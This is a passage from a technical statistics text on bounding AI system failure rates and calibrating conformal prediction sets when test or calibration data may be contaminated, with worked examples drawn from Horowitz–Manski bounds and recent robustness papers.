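Horowitz and Manski's example has a documented limit on the bad share, which is rare. It uses US Census Bureau figures on household income in 1989. The Bureau did not interview 4.5% of the 60,000 households in its sample, and about 8% of the people in the other households gave incomplete answers. The Bureau filled the gaps with imputed incomes. At most 7.6% of the sampled households were interviewed but had incomplete data. Together with the 4.5% not interviewed, this means imputed values affected at most 12.1% of households.

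| | Published data | Contaminated sampling | Corrupted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of households below $30,000 | 51.5% | 44.8–58.6% | 39.4–63.6% |
| Median income | not listed | $25,482–$33,026 | $21,954–$37,273 |

Here, contaminated sampling would mean that households with missing answers had the same income distribution as households that answered. That is a strong assumption, since people may withhold their income because it is unusually high or low. Without it, the share of households below $30,000 is uncertain by 12 percentage points in each direction.

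Testers can get the same kind of limit by logging every input for which the rig returned no usable result. If 80 of the 10,000 inputs have no usable result, they contribute at most 0.8% to ε_test, whatever their results would have been. The share of mislabelled results still needs a separate estimate.

### Before and after the data

Horowitz and Manski can bound the mean of the clean distribution P, although the mean has a breakdown point of 0. They hold the observed distribution Q fixed and let P vary, whereas Hampel holds P fixed and lets Q vary. The survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes this as the difference between choosing an estimator before collecting the data and asking afterwards what one can conclude from the data. Horowitz and Manski think robust statistics is more conservative than necessary, because it guards against outcomes that the data may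 already have excluded.

The identification breakdown point is the largest bad share at which the interval for a quantity still excludes both ends of its possible range. For a failure rate, it is the smaller of q and 1 − q under both kinds of sampling, where q is the observed failure rate. In the example it is 2%, because a bad share that large could account for every observed failure. This threshold would matter to a critic who wants to prove that the system sometimes fails, but not to developers who have promised a failure rate of at most 5%.

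Horowitz and Manski question whether robust estimates are worth reporting. If the data can only confine a quantity to an interval, they see no clear reason to report a single number. A researcher can report a robust estimate without saying how much of the data might be bad, but they don't accept this as a defence, because without a limit on the bad share nobody can tell how far off the estimate is. Their argument is strong for guarantees, which are upper limits anyway, but weaker for quick comparisons of many systems, where a rough number for each is good enough.

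### Graded losses

Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, use the mean to illustrate their bounds. Under contaminated sampling, the clean points make up a share 1 − ε of the observed distribution. Their mean is highest if the bad points are exactly the lowest share ε of the values, so the upper limit on the clean mean is the mean of the data after trimming that share. The lower limit is the mean after trimming the highest share ε. For pass/fail data, trimming the lowest values removes only passes, which again gives an upper limit of q/(1 − ε).

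The eleven values from 1.0 to 1.9 whose mean was 1.42 can serve as losses. If up to two of them are bad, dropping the two highest gives 1.32 and dropping the two lowest gives 1.50, so the clean mean lies between these numbers. (This ignores random error, which would be large with eleven points.)

Corrupted sampling also requires a known range for the losses, because the clean value hidden by a bad point could be anywhere in that range. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026), which extends such bounds to outcomes that are not single numbers, similarly assumes a known set of possible clean values in the corrupted case. If losses run from 0 to 10, the clean mean of the eleven values lies between 1.08 and 3.05. The upper limit averages the nine highest values with two hidden losses of 10.

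These limits respond to outliers differently from a robust estimate. If the largest value is 190 instead of 1.9, the lower limit stays at 1.32 but the upper limit rises to 22.4, while a trimmed mean that drops two values from each end is still 1.4. The trimmed mean is better if 190 is a typing error but dangerous to rely on if it is a real loss of a kind that will happen again, and we can't tell which it is from the data.

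An adversary can make the upper limit uselessly large with one enormous false loss, because the limit trims nothing from the top. This is an extreme case of the under-trimming that *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) warns against. The limit still holds while the bad share stays within ε. If the system's loss is capped, each bad point can raise the total by at most the cap, which limits the damage.

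### Bad inputs in the test and in deployment

A real guarantee may have to allow for contamination in both places. Suppose that up to 1% of the test data and up to 1% of the deployment inputs are bad. Under corrupted sampling the clean failure rate is at most 3%, and the worst-case rate in use is

0.99 × 3% + 1% = 3.97%.

This is below the 5% ceiling, but it doesn't allow for random error. Hoeffding's margin of 1.22 points raises the limit on the clean rate to 4.22% and the limit on the rate in use to 5.2%, so the certificate fails. For the same data, the exact binomial limit on q is 2.25%, which makes the clean rate at most 3.25% and the rate in use at most 4.2%, so the certificate holds.

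| Worst-case failure rate in use, 1% bad in each place | No random error | Exact binomial limit | Hoeffding's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated sampling in the test | 3.0% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Corrupted sampling in the test | 3.97% | 4.2% | 5.2% |

The exact limit of 4.2% assumes, as Horowitz and Manski do, that the test points are independent draws from Q. An adversary who sees the whole sample before changing 100 results could have hidden 100 of the 300 failures in a clean sample. The binomial limit for 300 failures is 3.3%, which makes the failure rate in deployment at most 4.3%, so the certificate still holds with a slightly smaller margin.

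More test data would tighten Hoeffding's limit. With about 14,000 inputs and the same observed failure rate, the corrupted-sampling certificate would pass. But no amount of test data can bring the bound below 3.97%, because that much of it comes from the shares of bad inputs in testing and deployment.

The larger the bad share of the test data, the smaller the bad share of deployment inputs the guarantee can tolerate. With the exact binomial limit and corrupted sampling, it tolerates 2.8% bad inputs in deployment if the test data are clean, 1.8% if 1% of the test data are bad, and 0.8% if 2% are. If 2.75% or more of the test data are bad, it tolerates no bad inputs in deployment.

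*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) defines a breakdown frontier as the weakest assumptions that, together with the data, still support a given conclusion. Horowitz and Manski's identification breakdown point is the special case in which only one assumption is weakened.

Masten and Poirier apply the idea to a study of how being a child soldier in northern Uganda affected later wages. They weaken the assumption that chance decided who became a soldier. They also let a share of people violate rank invariance, the assumption that a person would hold the same place in the wage ranking whether or not they had been a soldier. Weak enough conclusions held under failures of both assumptions at once. Some stronger conclusions were fairly robust to violations of rank invariance but sensitive to departures from random assignment.

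They also compute a lower confidence band for the frontier, since they estimate the frontier from a sample. The shares of 2.8%, 1.8% and 0.8% similarly allow for random error, because they start from the upper limit on q instead of the observed 2%.

### Out-of-scope requests

A bad share of 1% is small compared with some differences between test data and deployment data. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its prediction looks reliable. The developers certify the precision of its answers, meaning the share that are correct. One of the data sets, CLINC150, consists of requests that a classifier must sort by what the user wants. Out-of-scope requests, which match none of the categories, made up 6.25% of the pool used for certification and evaluation, but 18.18% of the data set's official test mixture.

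If nothing else about the requests changed, the test mixture would be a Huber mixture in which 12.7% of the inputs are additional out-of-scope requests, because the in-scope share falls from 93.75% to 81.82%, and 81.82/93.75 is 0.873. The study's default target is a precision of 0.90, so at most 10% of answers may be wrong. The breakdown share can't exceed that 10% ceiling, so no worst-case bound could have guaranteed the target precision under this shift, even for a classifier that made no mistakes before the shift.

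In a controlled experiment, Priye and colleagues raised the out-of-scope share to 30% without updating the certified thresholds, and precision fell to 0.753. The increase corresponds to a contaminated share of about 25%. In the worst case, a system that answered every request would have had a precision between 0.67 and 0.75, depending on how far below 10% its original error rate was, so the measured precision is just above that range. They do not report a precision at 18.18%.

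Abstaining can make the worst case worse. Let c be the share of clean inputs that the system answers and r the error rate on those answers. If every bad input gets an answer and the answer is wrong, the breakdown share satisfies

ε/(1 − ε) = c(τ − r)/(1 − τ).

For τ = 10% and r = 5%, the breakdown share is 5.3% if the system answers every clean request, 2.7% if it answers half of them, and about 0.6% if it answers a tenth. The share falls because a system that abstains more often gives fewer clean answers to offset the bad inputs. A good confidence score would reject many bad inputs, but Huber's model does not guarantee this.

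Priye and colleagues also tried to repair the certificate by reweighting the calibration data to match the new out-of-scope share. When they knew that share, precision rose to 0.935, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. When they estimated it, the system answered 68.7% of requests at a precision of 0.867, below the target.

Reweighting can't help if the requests look the same but the correct answers have changed. The researchers simulated this by turning some confident correct predictions into errors. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating with new labels restored precision to 0.913 but roughly halved the share of requests that the system answered. At 10%, the recalibrated system never answered. A monitor that checked labels for 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% shift of this kind within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

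Allowing for contamination in advance narrows the margin between the true error rate and the ceiling, and a narrow margin takes many examples to certify. Priye and colleagues calculate that certifying fifty groups of requests at a precision of 0.90, with an 80% chance of success for each group, takes 450 answered examples per group if the true error rate is 5% and 13,407 if it is 9%.

### An attacker who chooses how often

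On a service open to the public, an attacker can choose ε_deploy, which so far has been a property of the environment. The attacker can also find one input on which the system fails and send it repeatedly, in which case h is actually 1. If the running example's system receives ten million legitimate requests, about 316,000 of these automated requests would raise the total failure rate to 5%. A script could send that many unless the service limits requests per account.

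A bound on the failure rate limits how many failures there are but not how much harm each one does, and an attacker may care only about the harm. Suppose one input in a million is bad, which is ten bad inputs in ten million uses. In the worst case, they raise the failure rate from 2% to 2.0001%. The guarantee still holds, since it tolerates about 30,000 times as many bad inputs. Ordinary users will have met about 200,000 failures in the same period. But if each of the ten bad inputs gives someone working instructions for a weapon, those ten failures could do far more harm than all the others together.

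Large-scale use causes a related problem even without an attacker. If a test of 10,000 inputs contains no failure of some severe kind, the exact 95% upper limit on its rate is about 0.03%, which still allows 3,000 such failures in ten million uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to improve on this by estimating the probability that each test input produces the harmful behaviour, which can be small but positive even when the model usually refuses. They then fit a straight line, on a suitable scale, to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to estimate the highest probability among many more inputs.

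Forecasts for up to 90,000 inputs, made from sets of up to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time when the target was a specific harmful output. They were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the transformed probabilities, was too low in 72% of cases. The largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test sets, so forecasting for billions of requests would require extrapolating much further.

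The forecasts also assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, so they account for the larger number of inputs in deployment but not for contamination. Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model. An adversary can also succeed by repeating the same input. An input with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a 99% chance in 459.

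When an attacker chooses the inputs, a limit on harm has to apply to each use. If no single use can cost more than $1,000, ten bad inputs cost at most $10,000, whatever the attacker sends. If the service also limits how many requests an account can make and how many accounts a person can open, the total harm an attacker can cause is bounded without any assumption about ε.

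## What can be guaranteed when the contaminated share is unknown

The bounds on failure rates in test data all assumed a known upper limit on ε_test. Developers rarely know ε_test (written ε in this section) and often have little evidence for an upper limit on it. How much this matters depends on what they want to claim.

Suppose a system fails on 1,000 of 10,000 test inputs. If the test data are known to be clean, a 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from about 9.4% to 10.6%. Cho and colleagues use a simple identity to show what happens without that knowledge:

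Bernoulli(0.1) = 0.9 Bernoulli(0) + 0.1 Bernoulli(1).

Suppose one system fails 10% of the time and is tested on clean data, while another never fails but is tested on data of which 10% are bad and always show a failure. Both tests produce results with the same distribution, Bernoulli(0.1), in which each result is a failure with probability 0.1 and a pass otherwise. If the developers cannot rule out a bad share of 10%, a valid interval for the failure rate must contain both 0 and 10%, so its length is at least 0.1 for any sample size. This is true even if the data happen to be clean.

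Let ε_max be the largest contaminated share that the developers consider possible. Horowitz and Manski's bounds then limit the clean failure rate to an interval roughly ε_max wide. At ε_max = 2%, the interval runs from 8.2% to 10.2%.

### The upper limit survives

Guaranteeing that the failure rate is below a ceiling requires only the upper end of the interval. Contaminated sampling weakens this end only slightly, because bad points can't remove the failures of the clean ones. Cho and colleagues use this to derive the upper limit C(p̂ + 1/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate and the constant C depends on the confidence level and on ε_max, not on the true ε. Applying the same argument to passes gives the lower end.

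For single pass/fail results, their explicit upper end is 2p̂ + 6 log(24/α)/n. With 200 failures in 10,000 inputs and α = 5%, this is about 4.4%, which is below the 5% ceiling. (Their proof requires ε_max to be smaller than some constant, which they don't specify.) Dividing the exact binomial limit of 2.25% by 1 − ε_max is tighter:

| Largest bad share considered possible | Limit on clean rate, contaminated sampling | Limit on clean rate, corrupted sampling |
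|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.27% | 3.25% |
| 5% | 2.37% | 7.25% |
| 10% | 2.50% | 12.25% |
| 50% | 4.50% | 52.25% |

The developers can keep their promise under contaminated sampling even if they know almost nothing about ε. Under corrupted sampling, they need good evidence about ε, because each additional point of ε_max raises the limit by a full point.

A test with no failures is the most favourable case. Contamination cannot make a system with a positive failure rate produce only passes in the long run, because failures on clean inputs would still appear. With no failures in 10,000 inputs, the 95% limit is 0.03% if the data are clean and 0.06% if we know only that ε is below one half. The paper's corresponding interval runs from 0 to 4 log(2/α)/n, which is about 0.15% here. But if someone could have deleted failures, the limit is 0.03% plus ε_max.

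Claims that depend on a lower bound for the failure rate on clean inputs are much harder to guarantee. Suppose system A fails on 2% of its test inputs and system B on 6%, and up to 10% of each test may be contaminated. B's failure rate on clean inputs could be 0 and A's could be 2.2%, so the data don't show that A is better.

### The cost for a normal mean

Test results can also be scores. Suppose that clean scores follow a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and standard deviation 1. If ε is known, the shortest valid interval for θ has length of order 1/√n + ε, which means that it equals this expression up to a constant factor. An interval around the sample median achieves this. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, proved that if the analyst knows only that ε is at most 5%, the best possible length is of order

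1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

If the data are clean, the second term vanishes but the first remains. Halving an interval of length 1/√n takes four times as much data, whereas halving one of length 1/√(log n) requires raising n to the fourth power, so a sample of 10,000 points would have to grow to 10¹⁶.

The analyst can compute the median without knowing ε, and its error is still of order 1/√n + ε. But without knowing ε, the analyst cannot say how large that error might be.

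The logarithm comes from how far into the tail a sample reaches. Compare clean data from a normal distribution with mean 0 to data from a normal distribution with mean r > 0 of which 5% are bad. For the two to have the same distribution, the contaminating distribution H must have density 20φ(x) − 19φ(x − r), where φ is the standard normal density. This expression is negative far enough to the right, where the shifted density is many times higher than the original. An exact match would therefore require removing clean points from the right tail, and Huber's adversary can only add points. But a sample of n points rarely reaches beyond about √(2 log n), so the two distributions only need to match up to there. This is possible for shifts up to about 0.05/√(2 log n), so the largest shift that can be hidden shrinks very slowly as the sample grows.

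### Inverting robust tests

The interval comes from testing every possible value of θ and keeping those that no test rejects. Each test must be valid for every contaminating distribution H and every ε up to ε_max.

Suppose the 10,000 scores are clean with mean 0, and the analyst allows for 5% bad data. About 24.2% of the scores lie above 0.7. By a standard inequality, with 95% confidence, the observed share above every threshold is within 1.36 percentage points of the true share. If θ were 0.1, clean points alone would put at least 0.95 × 27.4% = 26.1% of the distribution above 0.7. This exceeds 24.2% + 1.36% = 25.6%, so the test rejects θ = 0.1. Repeating this for all values of θ and all thresholds, in both directions, leaves an interval from about −0.084 to 0.084. Its length is 0.17, compared with 0.039 for an analyst who knows the data are clean. With a million scores, the lengths are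 0.074 and 0.0039.

Luo and Gao design their tests to distinguish a mean of θ with 5% bad data from a mean of θ − r with a share ε of bad data, for every ε between 0 and 5%. Each test counts the points beyond a threshold, which is further out for smaller ε. The analyst runs all the tests, so the interval is shorter when the data are cleaner, even though its formula doesn't contain ε. They also prove the converse, that any short valid interval would yield a good test. Since no test can detect the disguise described above, no valid interval can be shorter than the stated order.

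These results describe how the interval's length changes with n, but the constants also matter in practice. At n = 10,000 with clean data, their explicit formula gives an interval of length about 1.24, while their interval around the median, with ε fixed at 5%, has length 0.33. The method that is better in theory would give the shorter interval only with far more data.

They also show how the best length depends on ε_max. If ε_max is at most 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 points, not knowing the contaminated share lengthens the interval by at most a constant factor. For larger ε_max, the shortest adaptive interval has a length of roughly ε_max divided by √(log(nε_max²)). At n = 10,000 and ε_max = 5%, that divisor is less than 2. An analyst with a sample of this size would gain more from evidence that lowers ε_max from 5% to 1% than from a more sophisticated interval.

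### When even the slow rate is lost

For the normal distribution, the interval can keep shrinking slowly only because the tails are so thin. The Laplace distribution, whose density falls like exp(−|x|), has thicker tails, and a small shift changes its density by at most a constant factor everywhere. With 5% bad data, the adversary can hide a shift of up to 0.051 perfectly, so the interval never becomes shorter than that. The t-distributions have the same problem. The normal-mean result is therefore fragile, since it depends on the shape of the clean distribution far out in the tails, where there are few points to check it.

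The slow rate also disappears if the adversary can remove points. Two normal distributions whose means differ by 0.125 are within 5% of each other in total variation distance, so a valid interval must have length at least 0.125, no matter how much data there is.

Pass/fail data can give shorter intervals if they come in batches and contamination affects whole batches. Suppose a test has 100 batches of 100 inputs and the overall failure rate is 10%. If the system really fails 10% of the time, almost every batch contains some failures, whereas if the system never fails and 10 batches are contaminated, the other 90 contain none. Assuming all clean batches have the same failure rate, Cho and colleagues prove that for batches of m results the shortest achievable length falls roughly as 1/√m when m is large, multiplied by the same logarithmic terms as for the normal mean. They also study random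 networks in which some nodes are bad and every link involves two nodes, and there the interval does not shrink even when ε approaches 0.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Later work has found that the effect of not knowing the contaminated share varies widely. The table gives the order of the best interval length (or diameter, in several dimensions), omitting a logarithmic factor in the row for shared measurement noise.

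| Clean data and contamination | ε known | ε unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mean, Huber's mixture | 1/√n + ε | 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) |
| Normal mean, total variation ball | 1/√n + ε | does not shrink |
| Laplace mean, Huber's mixture | 1/√n + ε | does not shrink |
| Normal mean in d dimensions, Huber's mixture | √(d/n) + ε | 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) |
| Normal mean, bad points share the measurement noise | 1/√n + ε | n^(−1/4) + √ε |
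| Regression coefficient, only the noise contaminated | 1/((1 − ε)√n) | 1/((1 − ε)√n) |

In several dimensions, computation is also a problem. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds the optimal set by computing a one-dimensional interval in every direction and keeping the points that satisfy all of them. There are infinitely many directions, and no efficient way to do this is known. The paper also proves a lower bound for statistical-query algorithms, which see the data only through approximate averages. To reach a diameter of 1/√m, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or averages so precise that estimating them takes about d^m samples, up to a constant in the exponent. The paper's proposed algorithm matches this bound. Estimating the mean without knowing ε has neither problem.

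In linear regression, not knowing ε need not weaken the guarantee. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (Xie, Gao and Lafferty, 2025) assumes that the explanatory variables are clean and that the contaminated noise is independent of them. At the true coefficient, the residuals are just noise. If the explanatory variable is symmetric around zero, multiplying it by a bounded function of each residual gives terms with mean zero, whatever H is. The interval consists of all coefficients for which the average of these terms is within a threshold of zero, and the threshold doesn't depend on ε. The method tolerates contaminated shares close to one.

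A comparison of two system versions is roughly a regression in which only the outcomes can be contaminated if a coin flip decides which version handles each input, the outcome is a graded score, and the errors do not depend on the coin. The developers know that the explanatory variable, the version assigned to each input, is clean because they randomised it. If the explanatory variables can also be contaminated, the estimation error no longer vanishes as the sample grows.

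Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, study an intermediate case. Bradley Efron's model allows a share ε of the points to have arbitrary means, but the noise in every point comes from the same normal distribution. This fits an experiment in which some of the wrong objects were collected but all were measured properly. At ε = 0, the length of the confidence interval is of order n^(−1/4). For n = 10,000 this is 0.1, which lies between 1/√n, or 0.01, and 1/√(log n), or 0.33. If the variance of the noise is also unknown, the length is at least of order n^(−1/8), or 0.32.

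Analysts can get the shorter interval only if they assume Efron's model. Wang and colleagues prove that no interval valid for all of Huber's mixtures can reach the best length on data that follow that model.

### Why data cannot limit ε from above

If an unknown ε is so costly, the obvious remedy is to estimate it. But any observed distribution Q satisfies

Q = (1 − ε)Q + εQ

for every ε. The data are always compatible with the claim that 99% of the points are bad, as long as the bad points look like the clean ones. Knowing P exactly would not help, because H might itself consist largely of points that look like draws from P.

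A lower limit is possible if there is a model of the clean data. Since Q(A) ≥ (1 − ε)P(A) for every event A, it follows that

ε ≥ 1 − Q(A)/P(A).

Suppose that half of all clean inputs are longer than 200 words, but only 45% of the test inputs are. Then at most 90% of the test inputs can be clean, so ε is at least 10%. The best lower limit on ε uses the event A with the smallest ratio Q(A)/P(A), where Q is the test distribution and P is the clean one. That ratio is the largest share of Q that can come from P, a result that *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) attributes to Blanchard and colleagues (2010).

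The true ε equals this lower limit if H is irreducible with respect to P, meaning that H is not itself a mixture containing P. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) uses this condition because the proportion cannot be determined without further assumptions. The condition may be reasonable for faults that leave obvious traces, but it is a poor assumption about an adversary, who has an incentive to make some of his points look normal. It also cannot be tested from the data.

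The lower limit on ε must also allow for random error. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, proposed reporting the smallest value of the unknown quantity among all distributions close enough to the observed one to be plausible. With 10,000 inputs, the true share of long inputs could plausibly be as high as 46.4%, which reduces the lower limit on ε from 10% to about 7.3%. *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing* (2012) gives a lower confidence bound of this kind that holds for finite samples and any contaminating distribution.

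Data can therefore refute a claim that ε is at most 5%, as they do here, but no amount of data can confirm it. Confirming it requires knowledge of how the data were produced.

### Where values of ε come from

The figures that statisticians usually cite are general impressions. Hampel et al. (1986) wrote that routine data usually contain 1% to 10% gross errors. Horowitz and Manski quote this figure and add that the same book later seems to argue that a vague idea of the error probability is enough, or perhaps none at all. Huber's textbook gives the same range, 0.01 to 0.1, for the bad share of typical good data in the physical sciences. The lecture notes *Some notes on location and scatter functionals* (2005) question this because the claim is about error distributions, a restriction that may exclude most data sets, and because Huber's mixture leaves out ordinary departures from the normal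 distribution such as rounding.

Even if the range is right, it is too wide to settle whether the certificate is valid in the running example. Under corrupted sampling, the 5% ceiling holds if ε is at most 2.75%, so the certificate is valid only at the lower end of the range.

A relabelling audit can provide an upper limit on the contaminated share of a particular data set. Auditors check a random sample of the test records against a more reliable source and count the errors. They need the second source because they cannot identify the errors from the data alone. If a sample of 300 records contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the share of wrong records is 1%.

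If an audit of 500 records finds four errors, the 97.5% upper limit on the error rate is about 2%, or 204 of the 10,000 records. If all 204 are failures recorded as passes, which is the worst case, a clean test would have shown 404 failures instead of 200. The 97.5% binomial limit on the failure rate is then about 4.4%, so the system meets the 5% ceiling with an overall confidence of 95%. But if the auditors miss one error in five, this limit rises to almost 5%. That is a serious weakness, because auditors tend to miss the same ambiguous cases as the original graders. They can use their time better by checking only recorded passes, since a wrongly recorded failure just makes the limit too cautious.

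An audit of labels doesn't show whether the inputs came from the right source. To establish that, the developers need control over collection. If they wrote or verified 99% of the test inputs themselves and took 1% from public submissions, ε is at most 1% by construction, however malicious the submitters were. The census figure of 12.1% was a limit of this sort, since it came from records of which households had missing answers. Such a limit holds only if everything else is clean, and one compromised supplier can invalidate it. Developers have much less control over ε_deploy, and past traffic is weak evidence about future attackers.

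### One value or a curve

Developers can state the guarantee for a single value of ε, for example "at most 3.25% of clean inputs fail, provided at most 1% of the test records are wrong". This is easy to use, but a reader who thinks 3% of the records are wrong can't tell from it whether the 5% ceiling still holds.

They can instead report the limit as a function of ε, together with the breakdown share:

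| Sampling assumption | Limit on the clean failure rate | Breakdown share for the 5% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated sampling | 2.25%/(1 − ε) | 55% |
| Corrupted sampling | 2.25% + ε | 2.75% |

The 95% confidence applies to the whole curve at once, because the only random part is the 2.25% limit, which is the same for every ε. Readers can therefore choose ε after seeing the results, and the 95% confidence still holds. The curve is consistent with the lower bounds on interval length because each point on it applies only when the share of bad data is at most ε.

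Horowitz and Manski would object that a breakdown point is of interest only to someone who knows whether the contaminated share is above or below it. This is right, since a breakdown share of 2.75% is no evidence that ε is smaller than 2.75%. Readers of the curve have to judge that for themselves, and they may know less about the data than the developers do. A regulator who has to approve or reject the system needs a value of ε, and developers who choose it after seeing the breakdown share will be tempted to choose one just below it. Setting ε_max before the test, from an audit or data collection records, avoids this, and the curve then shows how far the true share could exceed ε_max before the guarantee fails.

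## Prediction sets calibrated on contaminated data

A limit on a failure rate describes a system as a whole, but someone who relies on a single prediction needs to know how far off it might be. Conformal prediction replaces the prediction with a set of possible answers. The probability that the set contains the true answer, called its coverage, is at least 1 − α, where the developers choose α. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the early 2000s. It uses held-out calibration data, and if a share ε_test of those points (written ε in this section) is bad, the sets can be too small or too large to be useful.

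### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a model predicts how many minutes a repair will take. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, puts an interval around each prediction in four steps:

1. Fit the model on training data and leave it fixed from then on.
2. Collect n calibration repairs that the model has not seen, and give each a score for how badly the model predicted it. The usual score is the absolute difference between the predicted and the actual time.
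3. Sort the scores and take the one with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. For n = 999 and α = 10%, this is the 900th smallest.
4. For a new repair, include every time whose score would be at most the threshold. If the threshold is 12 minutes and the model predicts 40, the interval runs from 28 to 52 minutes.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration repairs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. The new repair's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it is one of the 900 smallest with probability 90%.

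This argument works for any model. A bad model gives long intervals, but their coverage is still at least 90%. For the same reason, poisoned training examples cannot push coverage below 90% as long as the calibration data and the new point are clean. The 90% is an average over all repairs, so coverage can be lower for a particular kind of repair.

### Bad calibration scores

Now suppose that 50 of the 999 calibration points come from H and the new point comes from P. There are two extreme cases.

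If all 50 bad scores are lower than every clean one, the threshold, the 900th smallest score, is the 850th smallest of the 949 clean scores. The new score is equally likely to have any of 950 ranks among the clean ones, so the coverage is 850/950, or 89.5%. If all the bad scores are higher than every clean one, the threshold is the 900th smallest clean score. The coverage is then 900/950, or 94.7%, and the intervals are longer than necessary.

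For a large sample from the mixture, the threshold t satisfies

(1 − ε)F_P(t) + εF_H(t) = 1 − α,

where F_P(t) and F_H(t) are the probabilities that a clean and a bad score are at most t. Since F_H(t) lies between 0 and 1, the clean coverage F_P(t) satisfies

1 − α/(1 − ε) ≤ F_P(t) ≤ (1 − α)/(1 − ε).

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proved that the lower limit also holds for finite samples. For split conformal prediction, the proof is short. A new point drawn from the mixture instead of from P is exchangeable with the calibration points, so its interval misses the true value with probability at most α. The point is clean with probability 1 − ε, so (1 − ε) times the miss rate on clean points is also at most α.

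The table shows both extremes for α = 10%. The lengths assume normally distributed prediction errors and are in standard deviations.

| Bad share ε | Coverage, bad scores low | Length | Coverage, bad scores high | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 3.29 | 90% | 3.29 |
| 2% | 89.8% | 3.27 | 91.8% | 3.48 |
| 5% | 89.5% | 3.24 | 94.7% | 3.88 |
| 10% | 88.9% | 3.19 | 100% | infinite |

Coverage therefore has a much higher breakdown share than usefulness. The lower limit on coverage reaches zero only at ε = 1 − α, or 90%, and is still 80% at ε = 50%. The interval can become infinite at ε = α, or 10%, because 100 huge scores among 999 fill the top 100 ranks, which include the 900th smallest score. In classification, the prediction set can instead grow to contain every class. The original guarantee of 90% coverage can fail at any positive ε, so the 90% breakdown share applies to the weaker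 guarantee of 1 − α/(1 − ε).

An infinite interval is easier to notice than one that is slightly too short, so developers who look only at the length of their intervals would catch high bad scores but miss low ones.

### Large outliers

Real contamination is usually less extreme. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the loss of coverage is at most ε times the Kolmogorov distance between the distributions of clean and bad scores. There is no loss if bad scores tend to be larger than clean ones, meaning F_H(t) ≤ F_P(t) for every t.

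One simulation used a linear regression with normal errors, whose standard deviation was 1 for clean points and from 0 to 5 for the 20% of points that were bad. With a 90% target, coverage on clean test points was too low when the bad points' standard deviation was below about 1 and too high when it was above that. Coverage could not fall below 87.5%, the lower limit at ε = 20%.

They conclude that conformal prediction has some built-in robustness to large outliers. This holds for coverage, but large outliers make the intervals longer. If the regression is exact and the bad errors have standard deviation 3, the threshold is about 2.37 instead of 1.645, so the intervals are 44% longer than necessary and cover about 98% of clean points. The intervals stay finite even though ε is twice α, because many of the bad errors are small.

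### Correcting α

If the share of bad points is at most ε, developers can restore the promised coverage by running the method at α(1 − ε) instead of α. By the lower limit, the miss rate on clean points is then at most α(1 − ε)/(1 − ε) = α. This correction follows from the bound of Barber and colleagues. At ε = 5%, the correction lowers α from 10% to 9.5% and moves the threshold from the 900th to the 905th smallest of the 999 scores.

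Horowitz and Manski's reasoning about failure rates leads to the same number. Given the observed distribution and at most 5% bad points, the score that covers 90% of clean points lies somewhere between the observed quantiles at 85.5% and 90.5%. The corrected threshold is the upper end of this range, so no smaller correction would be safe. Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length Under Huber Contamination*, prove this by constructing, for any level above α(1 − ε), a clean and a contaminating distribution for which clean coverage is below 1 − α in every sufficiently large sample.

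If the data turn out to be clean, the correction lengthens the interval only modestly. With normal errors, the interval grows from 3.29 to 3.34 standard deviations at ε = 5%. Developers who know only that ε is below one half can use α/2, which lengthens it to 3.92 standard deviations, a 19% increase over the uncorrected interval. The upper limit on a failure rate under contaminated sampling also remained informative when little was known about ε.

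Raising the threshold makes the method more vulnerable to high scores from contaminated points. The intervals are guaranteed to stay finite only if ε is below the miscoverage level at which the method runs. The corrected level is α(1 − ε), so this requires ε < α(1 − ε), or ε < α/(1 + α), which is 9.1% for α = 10%. Above that share of contamination, no setting guarantees both 90% coverage and finite intervals.

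Barber and colleagues also let the developers weight each calibration point. With independent data, the miss rate is then at most α/(1 − ε̄), where ε̄ is the weighted average of the points' contaminated shares. Suppose 800 clean calibration points come from the developers' own records and 200 come from public submissions, of which up to 20% are bad. The average share is at most 4% with equal weights and 2.2% if the submissions get half weight. The developers have to choose the weights before looking at the scores. Very low weights also make the interval less precise, and if every weight is zero the interval is infinite.

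### When clean points can disappear

The multiplicative bound assumes that bad points only add to the clean distribution. Under corrupted sampling, an adversary can do more damage by replacing the 50 highest clean scores with 50 low ones. The 900th smallest score is then the one that was originally 850th, so coverage falls to 85%.

If two distributions are within total variation distance ε, the probability of any event differs between them by at most ε. Coverage on clean points is therefore at least 1 − α − ε.

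| Bad share ε (α = 10%) | Lowest coverage, Huber's mixture | Lowest coverage, total variation ball |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89.8% | 88% |
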